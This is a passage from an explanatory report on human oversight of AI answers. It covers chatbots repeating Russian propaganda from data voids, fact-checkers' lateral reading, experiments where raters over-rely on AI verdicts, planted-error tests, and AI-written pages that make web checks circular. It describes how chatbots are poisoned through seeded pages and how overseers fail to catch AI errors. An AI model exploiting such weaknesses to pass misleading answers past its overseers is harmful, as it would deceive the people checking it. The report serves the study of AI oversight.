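Early replies were divided. A commentary published by UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, took the Harvard study's side after ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had identified in an informal test. Riddle, a website about Russia, argued that the two sets of findings were compatible, since propaganda does best where reliable reporting is scarce. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, had also blamed data voids in a commentary, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and Sadeghi, also of NewsGuard, describes seeding and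 voids working together. Sadeghi adds that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sources. NewsGuard sells AI companies data for blocking such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Later results depend heavily on which questions are asked. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because they were data voids. The models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers tested, though they did so without any context or rebuttal only "on occasion". In a larger audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, and least often when the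 questions about Ukraine are general. A low average rate can therefore hide a high rate on obscure questions.

There is evidence for both explanations. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no rise in hostile-state sources before the Latvian election and attribute the differences between languages mainly to how AI assistants retrieve pages. A study by the think tank Demos, described in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), suggests that false material is being planted on credible-looking websites so that chatbots will find it. About one in six of the 3,000 chatbot answers in that study supported claims from a Russian propaganda organisation.

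An overseer faces the same difficulty whether the false pages are there by design or by accident. When a chatbot searches the web for a name that has little reliable material about it, an overseer who searches for the same name may find the page the chatbot used. That page will agree with the answer only because the answer came from it.

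## Do the search habits of professional fact-checkers prevent the error?

An overseer who finds a web page that agrees with an AI answer still has to decide whether to trust the page. Professional fact-checkers usually decide by leaving the page to look up what other sources say about it and its publisher, a habit known as lateral reading. They often reach a verdict before reading the page properly. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) described the habit in *Lateral Reading* after watching 45 people judge live websites. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, ten were historians with doctorates, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University.

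### How the three groups did

Participants could search the web as they normally would and thought aloud while they worked. In one task they compared two articles about bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 people that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website looks like that of a neutral medical body.

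All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College's. Seven historians mentioned the College article's list of references as a reason to trust it. One said they were "all academic journals", but four of the ten weren't, including two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary.

The second task was about minimumwage.com, a site that argues against raising wages. It describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization". Neither this site nor the institute's mentions that both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. In the third task, participants had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch,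 a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict on the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Verdict on the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Verdict on minimumwage.com before a hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| People who found the firm behind it | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time they took | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
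| Answer on who paid the legal costs (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to find the payer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The question about legal costs is the most like checking a fact in an AI answer, and fact-checkers were the slowest to answer it. They scored higher largely because they used better sources. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on the website of a teachers' union that opposed the lawsuit, and looked no further. One fact-checker took 50 seconds to find it and then confirmed it in the Washington Post. Both were right, but a correct name from a single questionable source earned only 1 point out of 4. So the task shows that fact-checkers had better grounds for their answers, but not that they were right much more often.

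The other two tasks also favoured the fact-checkers, because Wineburg and McGrew chose sites with agendas that were easy to miss and gave points for uncovering them. Fact-checkers also know many publishers by name, which may explain part of their lead. But two of the historians searched much as the fact-checkers did and judged the sites well, so the search habit probably matters too.

### Lateral reading and click restraint, step by step

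The fact-checkers' method comes down to five steps:

1. Look at the page only long enough to see who publishes it. Fact-checkers left the College's first page after 32 seconds on average.
2. Open a new tab and search for the publisher's name, in quotation marks, adding a word such as "funding" if necessary.
3. Read the list of results before opening any of them, including the web addresses and the short extracts. Skip pages that the publisher runs. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint.
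4. Open a few of the best results and find out who is behind the publisher, following important statements back to the sources they cite.
5. Return to the original page and read it with this in mind, or abandon it.

One fact-checker spent six seconds on the minimum-wage article before looking up the institute. She skipped the first four results and opened SourceWatch, which described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm. She then followed its citation to a radio story about a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign of an office. This took a little over two minutes.

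Searching for a claim mostly shows who else has made it. Searching for the publisher's name can show whether the publisher has a reason to mislead, but this can fail too. One historian typed "minimum wage.com", with a space and no quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She tried once more, then gave up and went back to reading its website.

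Lateral reading also works only if someone reliable has written about the publisher. In a data void, a new or obscure site may have no reputation to look up. Reputable publishers make mistakes too, so lateral reading might not have helped the rater who looked up elephants and mirrors.

### Can people learn these habits?

Students rarely read laterally until someone teaches them to. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour lessons to an online nutrition course at an American university. Before the lessons, 3 of the 87 students left a website about climate change to look it up elsewhere, and afterwards 67 did. Average scores on the whole test rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13.

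However, 31 of the 67 students who read laterally still trusted the site or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. Both climate sites in the test denied the scientific consensus, so this task couldn't show whether students had also learned to trust good sites. The study also had no control group and didn't measure how long the gains lasted.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who had six class sessions on fact-checking in a civics course with a control group of 94 who had the usual lessons from the same instructors. Both groups then judged four items, such as a photograph or a news story. Depending on the item, 14% to 44% of the taught students read laterally and reached the right verdict, compared with at most about 1% of the control group. But 39% of the taught students never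 did both on the same item.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the lessons improved students' judgment, because those who reached the right verdict without leaving the page didn't count as successes. The study gives another reason to be wary of surveys about checking. Before the lessons, students said they used such methods somewhere between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly any used them in the test.

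*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, combining 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. In the 14 studies of lateral reading, the average benefit was 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.75), which puts the average taught person ahead of about 71% of untaught people. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small harm (−0.34) to a very large benefit (1.44).

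Across all the teaching methods, lessons changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29). Breakstone and colleagues similarly found that many students left the page but still misjudged it. Few of the 64 studies tested people again later.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a newer trial of 2,666 adults in a nationally representative German sample. Some learned lateral reading and others a strategy for searching for specific claims. Both lessons improved discernment slightly, although some of the gains were too small to rule out chance. Two weeks later all groups had improved, and the groups that took a lesson no longer did detectably better than the control group.

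Neither lesson appeared to backfire. Teaching people a strategy may therefore avoid the harm Aslett and colleagues found when they only told people to search, although the trials differed in other ways. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while the search strategy raised trust in trustworthy ones. An overseer needs both effects, since the first reduces over-reliance and the second reduces under-reliance.

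Some evidence also suggests that looking outside the page works better than studying it closely. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports an experiment with 1,336 people. Those who learned to consult outside sources believed more true news and less false news, while those who learned to look for warning signs in the content, such as unusual formatting, became more sceptical of both.

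### Why AI answers need a different procedure

These studies taught people to judge websites, images and news, and Fendt and colleagues found no study for their review that used a language model in its teaching. In lateral reading, people judge a claim partly by its publisher's reputation, but a chatbot's reputation is the same for every answer. If participants in Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues had looked up the AI, they would have learned that it was usually right, which they already knew, but not which of its answers were wrong.

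When a chatbot cites web pages, an overseer can look up their publishers. But a page from an excellent publisher may not support the sentence that cites it, and the overseer can only find out by opening the page and reading the relevant passage. This check goes against lateral reading, in which fact-checkers save time by reading as little of a page as possible. An overseer may be tempted to skip it and trust a list of respectable names, as the historians did with the College's references.

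### One AI answer, checked step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes that thousands of Black soldiers fought for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, including two battalions under General Stonewall Jackson, and cites the school textbook *Our Virginia*. The textbook is real, and Wineburg and McGrew use it as an example of how false claims spread.

The overseer starts by splitting the answer into three claims: that thousands of Black soldiers fought for the Confederacy, that two battalions served under Jackson, and that these statements appear in the textbook. Only the claim about the textbook is true, and it is the easiest to confirm. Someone who checked only the citation would find it accurate and might become more confident in the other two claims.

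The next step is to trace the story back towards its first publication. When the Washington Post asked the textbook's author about her sources in 2010, she said she had done her research on the internet. One of the websites she used belonged to the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that honours Confederate soldiers. The overseer can now use ordinary lateral reading, because the claim has a publisher with an interest in it. Other pages that took the story from this group add no evidence.

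The overseer then searches in neutral words. "Black battalions Stonewall Jackson" would tend to bring up pages that repeat the story, so "Confederate policy on Black soldiers" is a better query. According to Wineburg and McGrew, the only Confederate document about drafting Black soldiers is an order from March 1865, 17 days before General Lee surrendered. Jackson had died in May 1863. The overseer should write these dates down before going back to the chatbot's answer.

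Last, the overseer looks for the best source against their current view. Someone who still leans towards accepting the answer might find Kevin Levin's *Searching for Black Confederates*, a 2019 book that calls the story the war's "most persistent myth". Someone who leans towards rejecting it should look for enlistment or pay records from Jackson's army. Two battalions would probably have left such records, so finding none after a thorough search counts against the claim.

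This case was easier than most because a newspaper had already traced the story and historians had studied it. In a data void, an overseer may be able to trace a claim only as far as a page that gives no source. The procedure would also take longer than the three minutes some raters had, so overseers would have to save it for the claims that matter most to the answer.

### Which steps have researchers tested?

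There is some evidence for each step, but most of it comes from other tasks.

| Step | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | People judged Gemini's answers one sentence at a time (Jain and colleagues) | Doesn't show whether splitting helped |
| Trace each claim to its first publication | Brodsky and colleagues taught students to find the original, and 29% of them judged a photograph correctly by reading laterally, against 1% of the control group | Students learned several methods at once, and the item wasn't an AI answer |
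| Search in neutral words | People who rejected false articles had moved further from the headline's wording (Elsweiler and colleagues) | Search tips didn't significantly improve the results |
| Write down the findings before comparing | An AI judge accepted far fewer wrong maths answers when it wrote its own answer first (Zhou) | Not tested on people |
| Look for the best contrary source | People who read arguments for both options were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (Recchia and colleagues) | Unplanned analysis, and an AI supplied the arguments |

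None of these studies tested the steps together on AI answers. Even if the procedure works, it may be hard to get people to follow it, since search tips had little effect and the benefit of the German lessons was no longer detectable after two weeks. A company could instead build some of the steps into the rating task, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the rater has searched for the question and written down what they found. This would also stop raters from taking their search words from the answer.

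## What kind of search help makes human raters more accurate?

A company can also have an AI system do part of the searching and show raters its findings while they judge the claim. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of this help, which differed in how much of the AI's work the raters saw. In the first comparison, only one version made raters significantly more accurate. It showed them the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or its verdict.

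### How the AI passed hard cases to people

Gemini wrote the study's 1,918 sentences in answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and a second AI system, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked them. This fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted them, quoted the most relevant passages, explained what they meant for each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues scored the fact-checker against reference labels from specially trained raters, three for each sentence.

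The AI fact-checker's verdicts matched the reference labels for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But the majority vote was more accurate on sentences where the AI's verdicts were less consistent. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence. For 280 sentences, this share was 62% or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%.

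The researchers therefore accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and used the people's verdict for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, more often than either the people or the AI alone. The gain over the AI alone was only about 30 sentences out of 1,918, because people got about 200 of the 280 right and the AI about 169. It may be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

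This division of labour also leaves many of the AI's errors unexamined. The published percentages imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, but that only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 kept the AI's wrong verdict. The AI's runs can agree and still be wrong if they all find the same misleading pages. Errors that many web pages repeat may therefore be the least likely to reach a person.

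### Evidence with and without a verdict

In the next experiment, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help from the AI, and each of the others saw a different selection of its output. Everyone could search the web, so the experiment compares raters who searched with and without the AI's help. It can't show how they would have done without the web. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 hard sentences in three of the groups.

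| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters with no help, but only 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.)

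Quoted evidence helped raters when the AI was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than people working alone. This is over-reliance even in the strict sense Jain and colleagues use. It is easy to miss because overall accuracy, at 69.8%, was slightly higher than with no help.

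Discernment, the gap between how often raters agree with the AI's right verdicts and how often they agree with its wrong ones, shows the difference better. If we count every wrong rating on the AI's mistakes as agreement with the AI, raters without help agreed with 71% of its right verdicts and 39% of its wrong ones, a gap of about 33 points. The gap was 43 points when raters were given quoted evidence, and about 31 when they were also given reasoning and verdicts.

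The quotations seem to have helped. Raters who saw only the AI's search queries and results were right 68.7% of the time, hardly better than with no help, although they took longer than any other group. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees the quotations but not the AI's conclusion can still reach a different one.

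Another group saw two complete AI fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters showed no over-reliance, but they were right only 64.9% of the time. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a better version might help raters more.

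The benefit of quoted evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The benefit was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but quoted evidence was one of nine kinds of help compared with the same unassisted group. Even if none of them had any effect, at least one would look this strong almost a fifth of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent. The over-reliance that came with reasoning and verdicts was much too large to explain this way (p < 0.001).

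Paying raters for accuracy didn't eliminate their overreliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged from about 61% to 67%. But raters who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters who were offered the bonus but had no help. They may have believed that following the AI was the best way to earn the money.

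### The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the version with quoted evidence to get several ratings for each sentence. A majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. This is the study's best result, but the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so the raters had more experience than those in the earlier round, where combined accuracy was 89.3%.

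A third round suggests that practice explains much of the improvement. Individual raters without help were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority vote with the AI gave 90.3%, and showing them quoted evidence gave practically the same result, 90.5%. The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%, from 74.1% without help.

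People could take part in more than one version in this round, so what they learned from one display may have affected their work with another. Even so, a company can't assume that a display that helps new raters will still help them a few months later. Practised raters may already find most of the AI's evidence themselves, but its mistaken verdicts can still mislead them.

### Reading a supplied source

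Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, removed the search from the task. They gave each of 162 people 15 AI-written answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

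One group checked the answers against the full article, a second saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation. Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues also report how often people accepted the answers, which lets us estimate how they treated right and wrong ones. If *A* is accuracy, *C* is the share of answers accepted and 30% of answers are wrong, then people accepted a fraction (0.3 − *A* + *C*) / 0.6 of the wrong ones. The last two columns use this estimate.

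| Supporting material | Time per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 46 s | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 s | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 s | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

People with the explanation were only 5 points less accurate than those with the article, but they missed more than twice as many wrong answers. They also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other two groups did. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.2 with the explanation, 4.2 with the passages and 4.1 with the article, so the confidence ratings did not show that the explanation group was missing most of the errors.

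If the AI had been more accurate, with 95% of its answers right, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would have been about 95% with the explanation, 90% with the article and 84% with the passages. A company choosing by accuracy alone would then pick the explanation, even though people accept the most wrong answers with it.

The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the explaining AI to justify the answer even when it was wrong, though it sometimes objected. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether the answer seemed correct to it. An AI that tried to find mistakes might mislead people less. For lists and summaries, people seemed to do somewhat worse with three passages than with the whole article, perhaps because the passages left out something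 they needed, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers supplied the right source, so this tested raters' reading rather than their searching. The passages came from a search that used the words of the AI's answer, which is risky on the web but safe within one accurate article.

### Explanations and passages in earlier work

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5. They asked 80 people to judge difficult claims based on Wikipedia, half of them false. People with no help were right 59% of the time, and people who read ten retrieved passages were right 73% of the time. Those who read an AI explanation instead were right 74% of the time and took less than half as long as those who read the passages.

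When the AI's explanation was wrong, people who read only the explanation judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who read only the passages. People who read both judged 43% correctly, which was not reliably better than with the explanation alone, although they spent as long on each claim as people who had only the passages.

Si and colleagues also tried showing arguments for and against each claim. When the single explanation had been wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 56%, but when it had been right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. As with Google DeepMind's two-sided display, people relied less on the AI's mistakes but also benefited less from its correct answers.

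Passages didn't make people's confidence more reliable. In all the groups with help, people were too confident in their wrong judgments, and those with passages were more confident in their wrong judgments than those with only explanations. Each group had only 16 people and the model is now very old, so the exact figures matter less than the similar pattern found in later studies.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less over-reliance. In this experiment, 208 participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims and could click to open two evidence documents. Some also saw an explanation. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, and 32% or 39% when they had one, depending on its type. These differences could be due to chance.

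Easy access to the evidence may have protected participants. All but three opened at least one document, whereas people in earlier studies followed only 10% to 28% of the links to outside sites. But explanations still made people read less. Those who got one opened all the documents 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for those who didn't. Participants were also told that all the evidence was reasonably reliable, which can't be guaranteed for web search results.

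### Showing how uncertain the AI is

A display could instead show raters where the AI is unsure, so they know what to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered incorrectly. One group saw no uncertainty figures. The others saw one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could follow the AI's links or search Google from the same screen.

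People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step clicked on fewer links and made fewer searches than people who saw none. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often. The display was a diagram of arguments for and against the main claim, with an uncertainty figure for each argument. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. The same model wrote the answer and produced the figures, so the figures were not independent evidence.

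These people agreed with the AI no more often than the group without figures, were less confident in their own answers, and searched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so blind trust alone doesn't explain the effect. But their better-aimed searching didn't make them more accurate than the group without figures (64.6% correct, compared with 65.7%). Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, also without improving accuracy.

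The uncertainty figures were often too low for wrong answers, because the researchers deliberately used the kind of estimates that current systems produce. Better estimates might help more. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI's confidence was fairly accurate and useful for deciding which sentences to send to people, but showing it to those people together with the verdict still led to over-reliance. A company may therefore do better to use confidence to choose cases without showing it to raters.

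### When evidence helps

Raters were more accurate when displays gave them evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. A verdict or a persuasive explanation saves time, but it also gives raters an answer to agree with before they have looked at the evidence. The freelancers who became more confident in wrong answers during their own research had also seen the AI's answer first.

Search help that leaves out the verdict must also show raters specific evidence directly, since they gained little from a list of search results and people often don't follow links. Raters also need enough time and skill to interpret the evidence. Villavicencio and colleagues chose questions that most laypeople couldn't easily answer, and even people who checked carefully often got them wrong.

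The material must also be able to expose the error. The researchers at CSIRO supplied an article that contained the right answer, and Si and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages that usually did. The Google DeepMind study is closer to a real web check because its AI had to find evidence on the open web. But the reported results don't separate errors that few pages contain from errors that many pages repeat. In a data void, an AI could quote accurately from pages that are all wrong, and the rater would see convincing evidence for a mistake even if the AI showed no verdict.

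People must also be able to add something to the AI's judgment. Across all 1,918 sentences, people with AI help did better than people without it but still worse than the AI alone. Help was worthwhile only after the researchers found a group of sentences on which people were better than the AI. That group may shrink or change as AI systems improve, so a company would have to keep looking for it.

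### How an organisation can test its own raters

An organisation can test whether a display works for its own raters by giving them answers it knows are right or wrong and counting how often they judge each kind correctly. Ordinary work contains too few errors for this. If 5% of an AI's answers are wrong, raters would have to judge 2,000 of them to produce 100 judgments of wrong answers, and even then the estimated share of errors caught could be off by about 10 points in either direction. Planting errors greatly reduces the number of answers raters have to judge.

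Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, give an example from another task. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and could revise theirs. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but not that they had planted errors. They later discarded 8 of the 34 planted errors, for example because nobody could have recognised them from the video alone.

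Dong and colleagues measured whether experts could tell good AI output from bad by having them rate how much they agreed with each of the AI's scores. For a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one sound score, there was a 77% chance that an expert agreed less with the planted error, compared with 50% for guessing.

When testing web checks, the choice of errors matters most. Irons and colleagues planted a wrong answer that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A search should expose an invented error like that far more easily than a mistake the AI learned from the web. The test should therefore include real AI mistakes that experts have found, and note which ones a search appears to confirm. It should also include answers that mislead by omission. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems review them.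 Seven went undetected by all of the systems, and all seven were omissions. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

The test could then run as follows:

1. Mix right and wrong answers, and assign raters at random to the displays under comparison.
2. Have each rater judge an answer and state their confidence before searching.
3. Let most of the raters search, while a control group judges the same answers again without searching.
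4. Record everyone's verdict and confidence a second time.
5. Report the results separately for right and wrong answers.

The control group shows how much people change their minds just from looking at an answer twice. The organisation would need about 400 judgments of wrong answers for each display to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two displays, and more if the same few answers or raters supply most of the judgments.

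Recording raters' confidence can reveal harm that their verdicts alone don't show. In the invented example below, raters judge 100 wrong answers. If a rater accepts an answer with less than 70% confidence, the company sends it to a second rater.

| What happens to 100 wrong answers | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rejected | 55 | 60 |
| Accepted with low confidence and sent to a second rater | 30 | 10 |
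| Accepted with high confidence and passed | 15 | 30 |

Searching helped raters reject five more wrong answers, but twice as many now pass without a second review. The company would need the same table for right answers to see how many more of those now skip a second review. If the number is large, the company might accept some extra errors.

Two studies of people overseeing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, found this gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI that wrote programs, and they were often highly confident while missing faults that produced no visible failure. Many had run only general checks that couldn't have revealed those faults. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident,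 but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that chose a display by how confident its raters felt could therefore easily pick one that doesn't make them more accurate.

A test with many planted errors may also make raters more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. Scattering a few planted answers among real ones over several weeks would be more realistic, as long as the company removes the planted answers before it trains a model or publishes anything. It would also show whether the display still helps raters after some practice.

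## How does AI-written web content make a check circular?

Hiding an AI's verdict from raters gives them little protection if AI also wrote the web pages they use as evidence. A check is circular when its evidence comes from the claim being checked, or from an AI system that makes the same error. An AI's mistake can return to an overseer as evidence in this way:

1. A language model states something false.
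2. Someone publishes the model's text on a web page, often without noticing the mistake.
3. A search engine ranks the page high enough for people to see it.
4. An overseer or another AI system finds the page and counts it as support.
5. Developers train later models on copies of the web that include the page, and those models may repeat the mistake.

The check has already failed by step 4. Step 5 also weakens another common check, which is to ask a different chatbot.

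### Three kinds of AI-written page

Suppose a chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1931, and an overseer finds a web page with the same date. The page may be a blog post where someone pasted the chatbot's answer, in which case the match adds no evidence. It may be a travel site's article written by a different model, which learned the same wrong date from the same old guidebook. Or an AI may have written the article from the city's records, in which case the date is about as reliable as the records. All three pages would look much the same to the overseer.

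Text from a different model is the hardest to weigh as evidence. Different models can give the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, as they did in the medical genetics tests, so their agreement may be least reliable on the questions where overseers most need help.

### Documented cases of the loop

In the best-documented case, from July 2023, Daniel Griffin asked two chatbots to summarise "A Short History of Searching" (1948), a nonexistent paper attributed to the information theorist Claude Shannon. Both chatbots described the paper, and Griffin posted their answers on a blog as an example of how such models fail. In September, he found that the false information had reached Bing through his post, according to Boing Boing's *AI search chatbots output lies nonsense and hallucinations* (2023). TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* reports that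 Microsoft corrected the error. Microsoft also suggested that the problem is more likely on subjects with little human-written material (data voids).

This case clearly shows a model's error reaching a search engine, because Griffin had the original answers and could compare them with Bing's. It doesn't show that anyone believed the error or that a later model learned it.

In other cases a person made up the claim. In early 2024, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania and uploaded fake research about it. Chatbots later described the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A peer-reviewed journal also cited the fake research, according to aicentral's *Bixonimania*, a commentator's newsletter. Ray's *The AI Slop Loop* describes a test by the BBC journalist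 Thomas Germaine, who published a joke article naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's AI overviews and the Gemini app had repeated the claim. These tests show how easily a page can mislead an AI system, but the false claims didn't start with a model.

In Search Engine Journal, Ray also describes a pattern closer to a full loop. An AI-written article includes a made-up detail about a Google update, automated sites copy it, and AI search engines then treat the number of copies as confirmation. Ray says this is common but calls the explanation a "working theory", so the loop is much less well established than the Shannon case.

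AI systems also cite other AI systems' writing. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini had begun citing Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI generated content*, ChatGPT used it for more obscure queries. An overseer who follows such a citation is comparing one model's answer with another model's writing.

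### How much of the web does AI write?

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers also use to train models. Since early 2025, the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the previous two years.

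AI text is less common on the sites that overseers would normally prefer. Visokay and colleagues put the share at about 6% on .gov and .edu sites and 29.5% on .com sites. It was about 12% on the most central sites, which many other well-connected sites link to, and 27.5% on the least connected ones. Overseers may therefore be more likely to find AI text when they check a question that only small, obscure sites cover.

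Other estimates range from 10% to about half, mostly because they count different things. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages collected in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for English-only pages of any age. Both teams used Common Crawl, but Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and corrected for AI text that detectors miss, which probably explains part of the gap. The marketing firm Graphite counted only articles and lists, and found that AI has been the main author of about half of the new ones in English since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

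For an overseer, the share of search results that AI wrote matters more than its share of the web. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and classified the sites that appeared. AI had written most of the text on 13.6% of the sites it could classify. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches.

Graphite, by contrast, says that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google. The two findings concern different search engines. He and Govindan also looked at sites already in the top 20 results, while Graphite looked at whether articles appeared in the results at all.

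### What AI detectors miss

All these figures depend on detectors, programs that judge from a text's style whether AI wrote it. Search Engine Journal points out that the Pew and Graphite estimates both rely at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram, so they are not fully independent evidence that AI text has increased.

Detectors do better on researchers' test texts than on real articles. Graphite reports error rates below 2%. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 400 test texts. But on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, each detector missed about 30%. People may have written some of those articles, which would make the detectors look worse than they are.

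Older detectors can also miss text from new models. He and Govindan's system uses a free detector called Binoculars. In 2025, the system detected nearly all of the sites they had made with the AI website builder Wix, but after Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, it detected none of 67 new ones. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

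It is also hard to say how much of a text is AI-generated, because people use AI in so many ways (UTS, 2026). Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't identify a circular check. It would miss a chatbot's mistake that a person had repeated in their own words, and it could flag a historian's careful article that an AI had polished.

### What happens when AI pages fill the search results?

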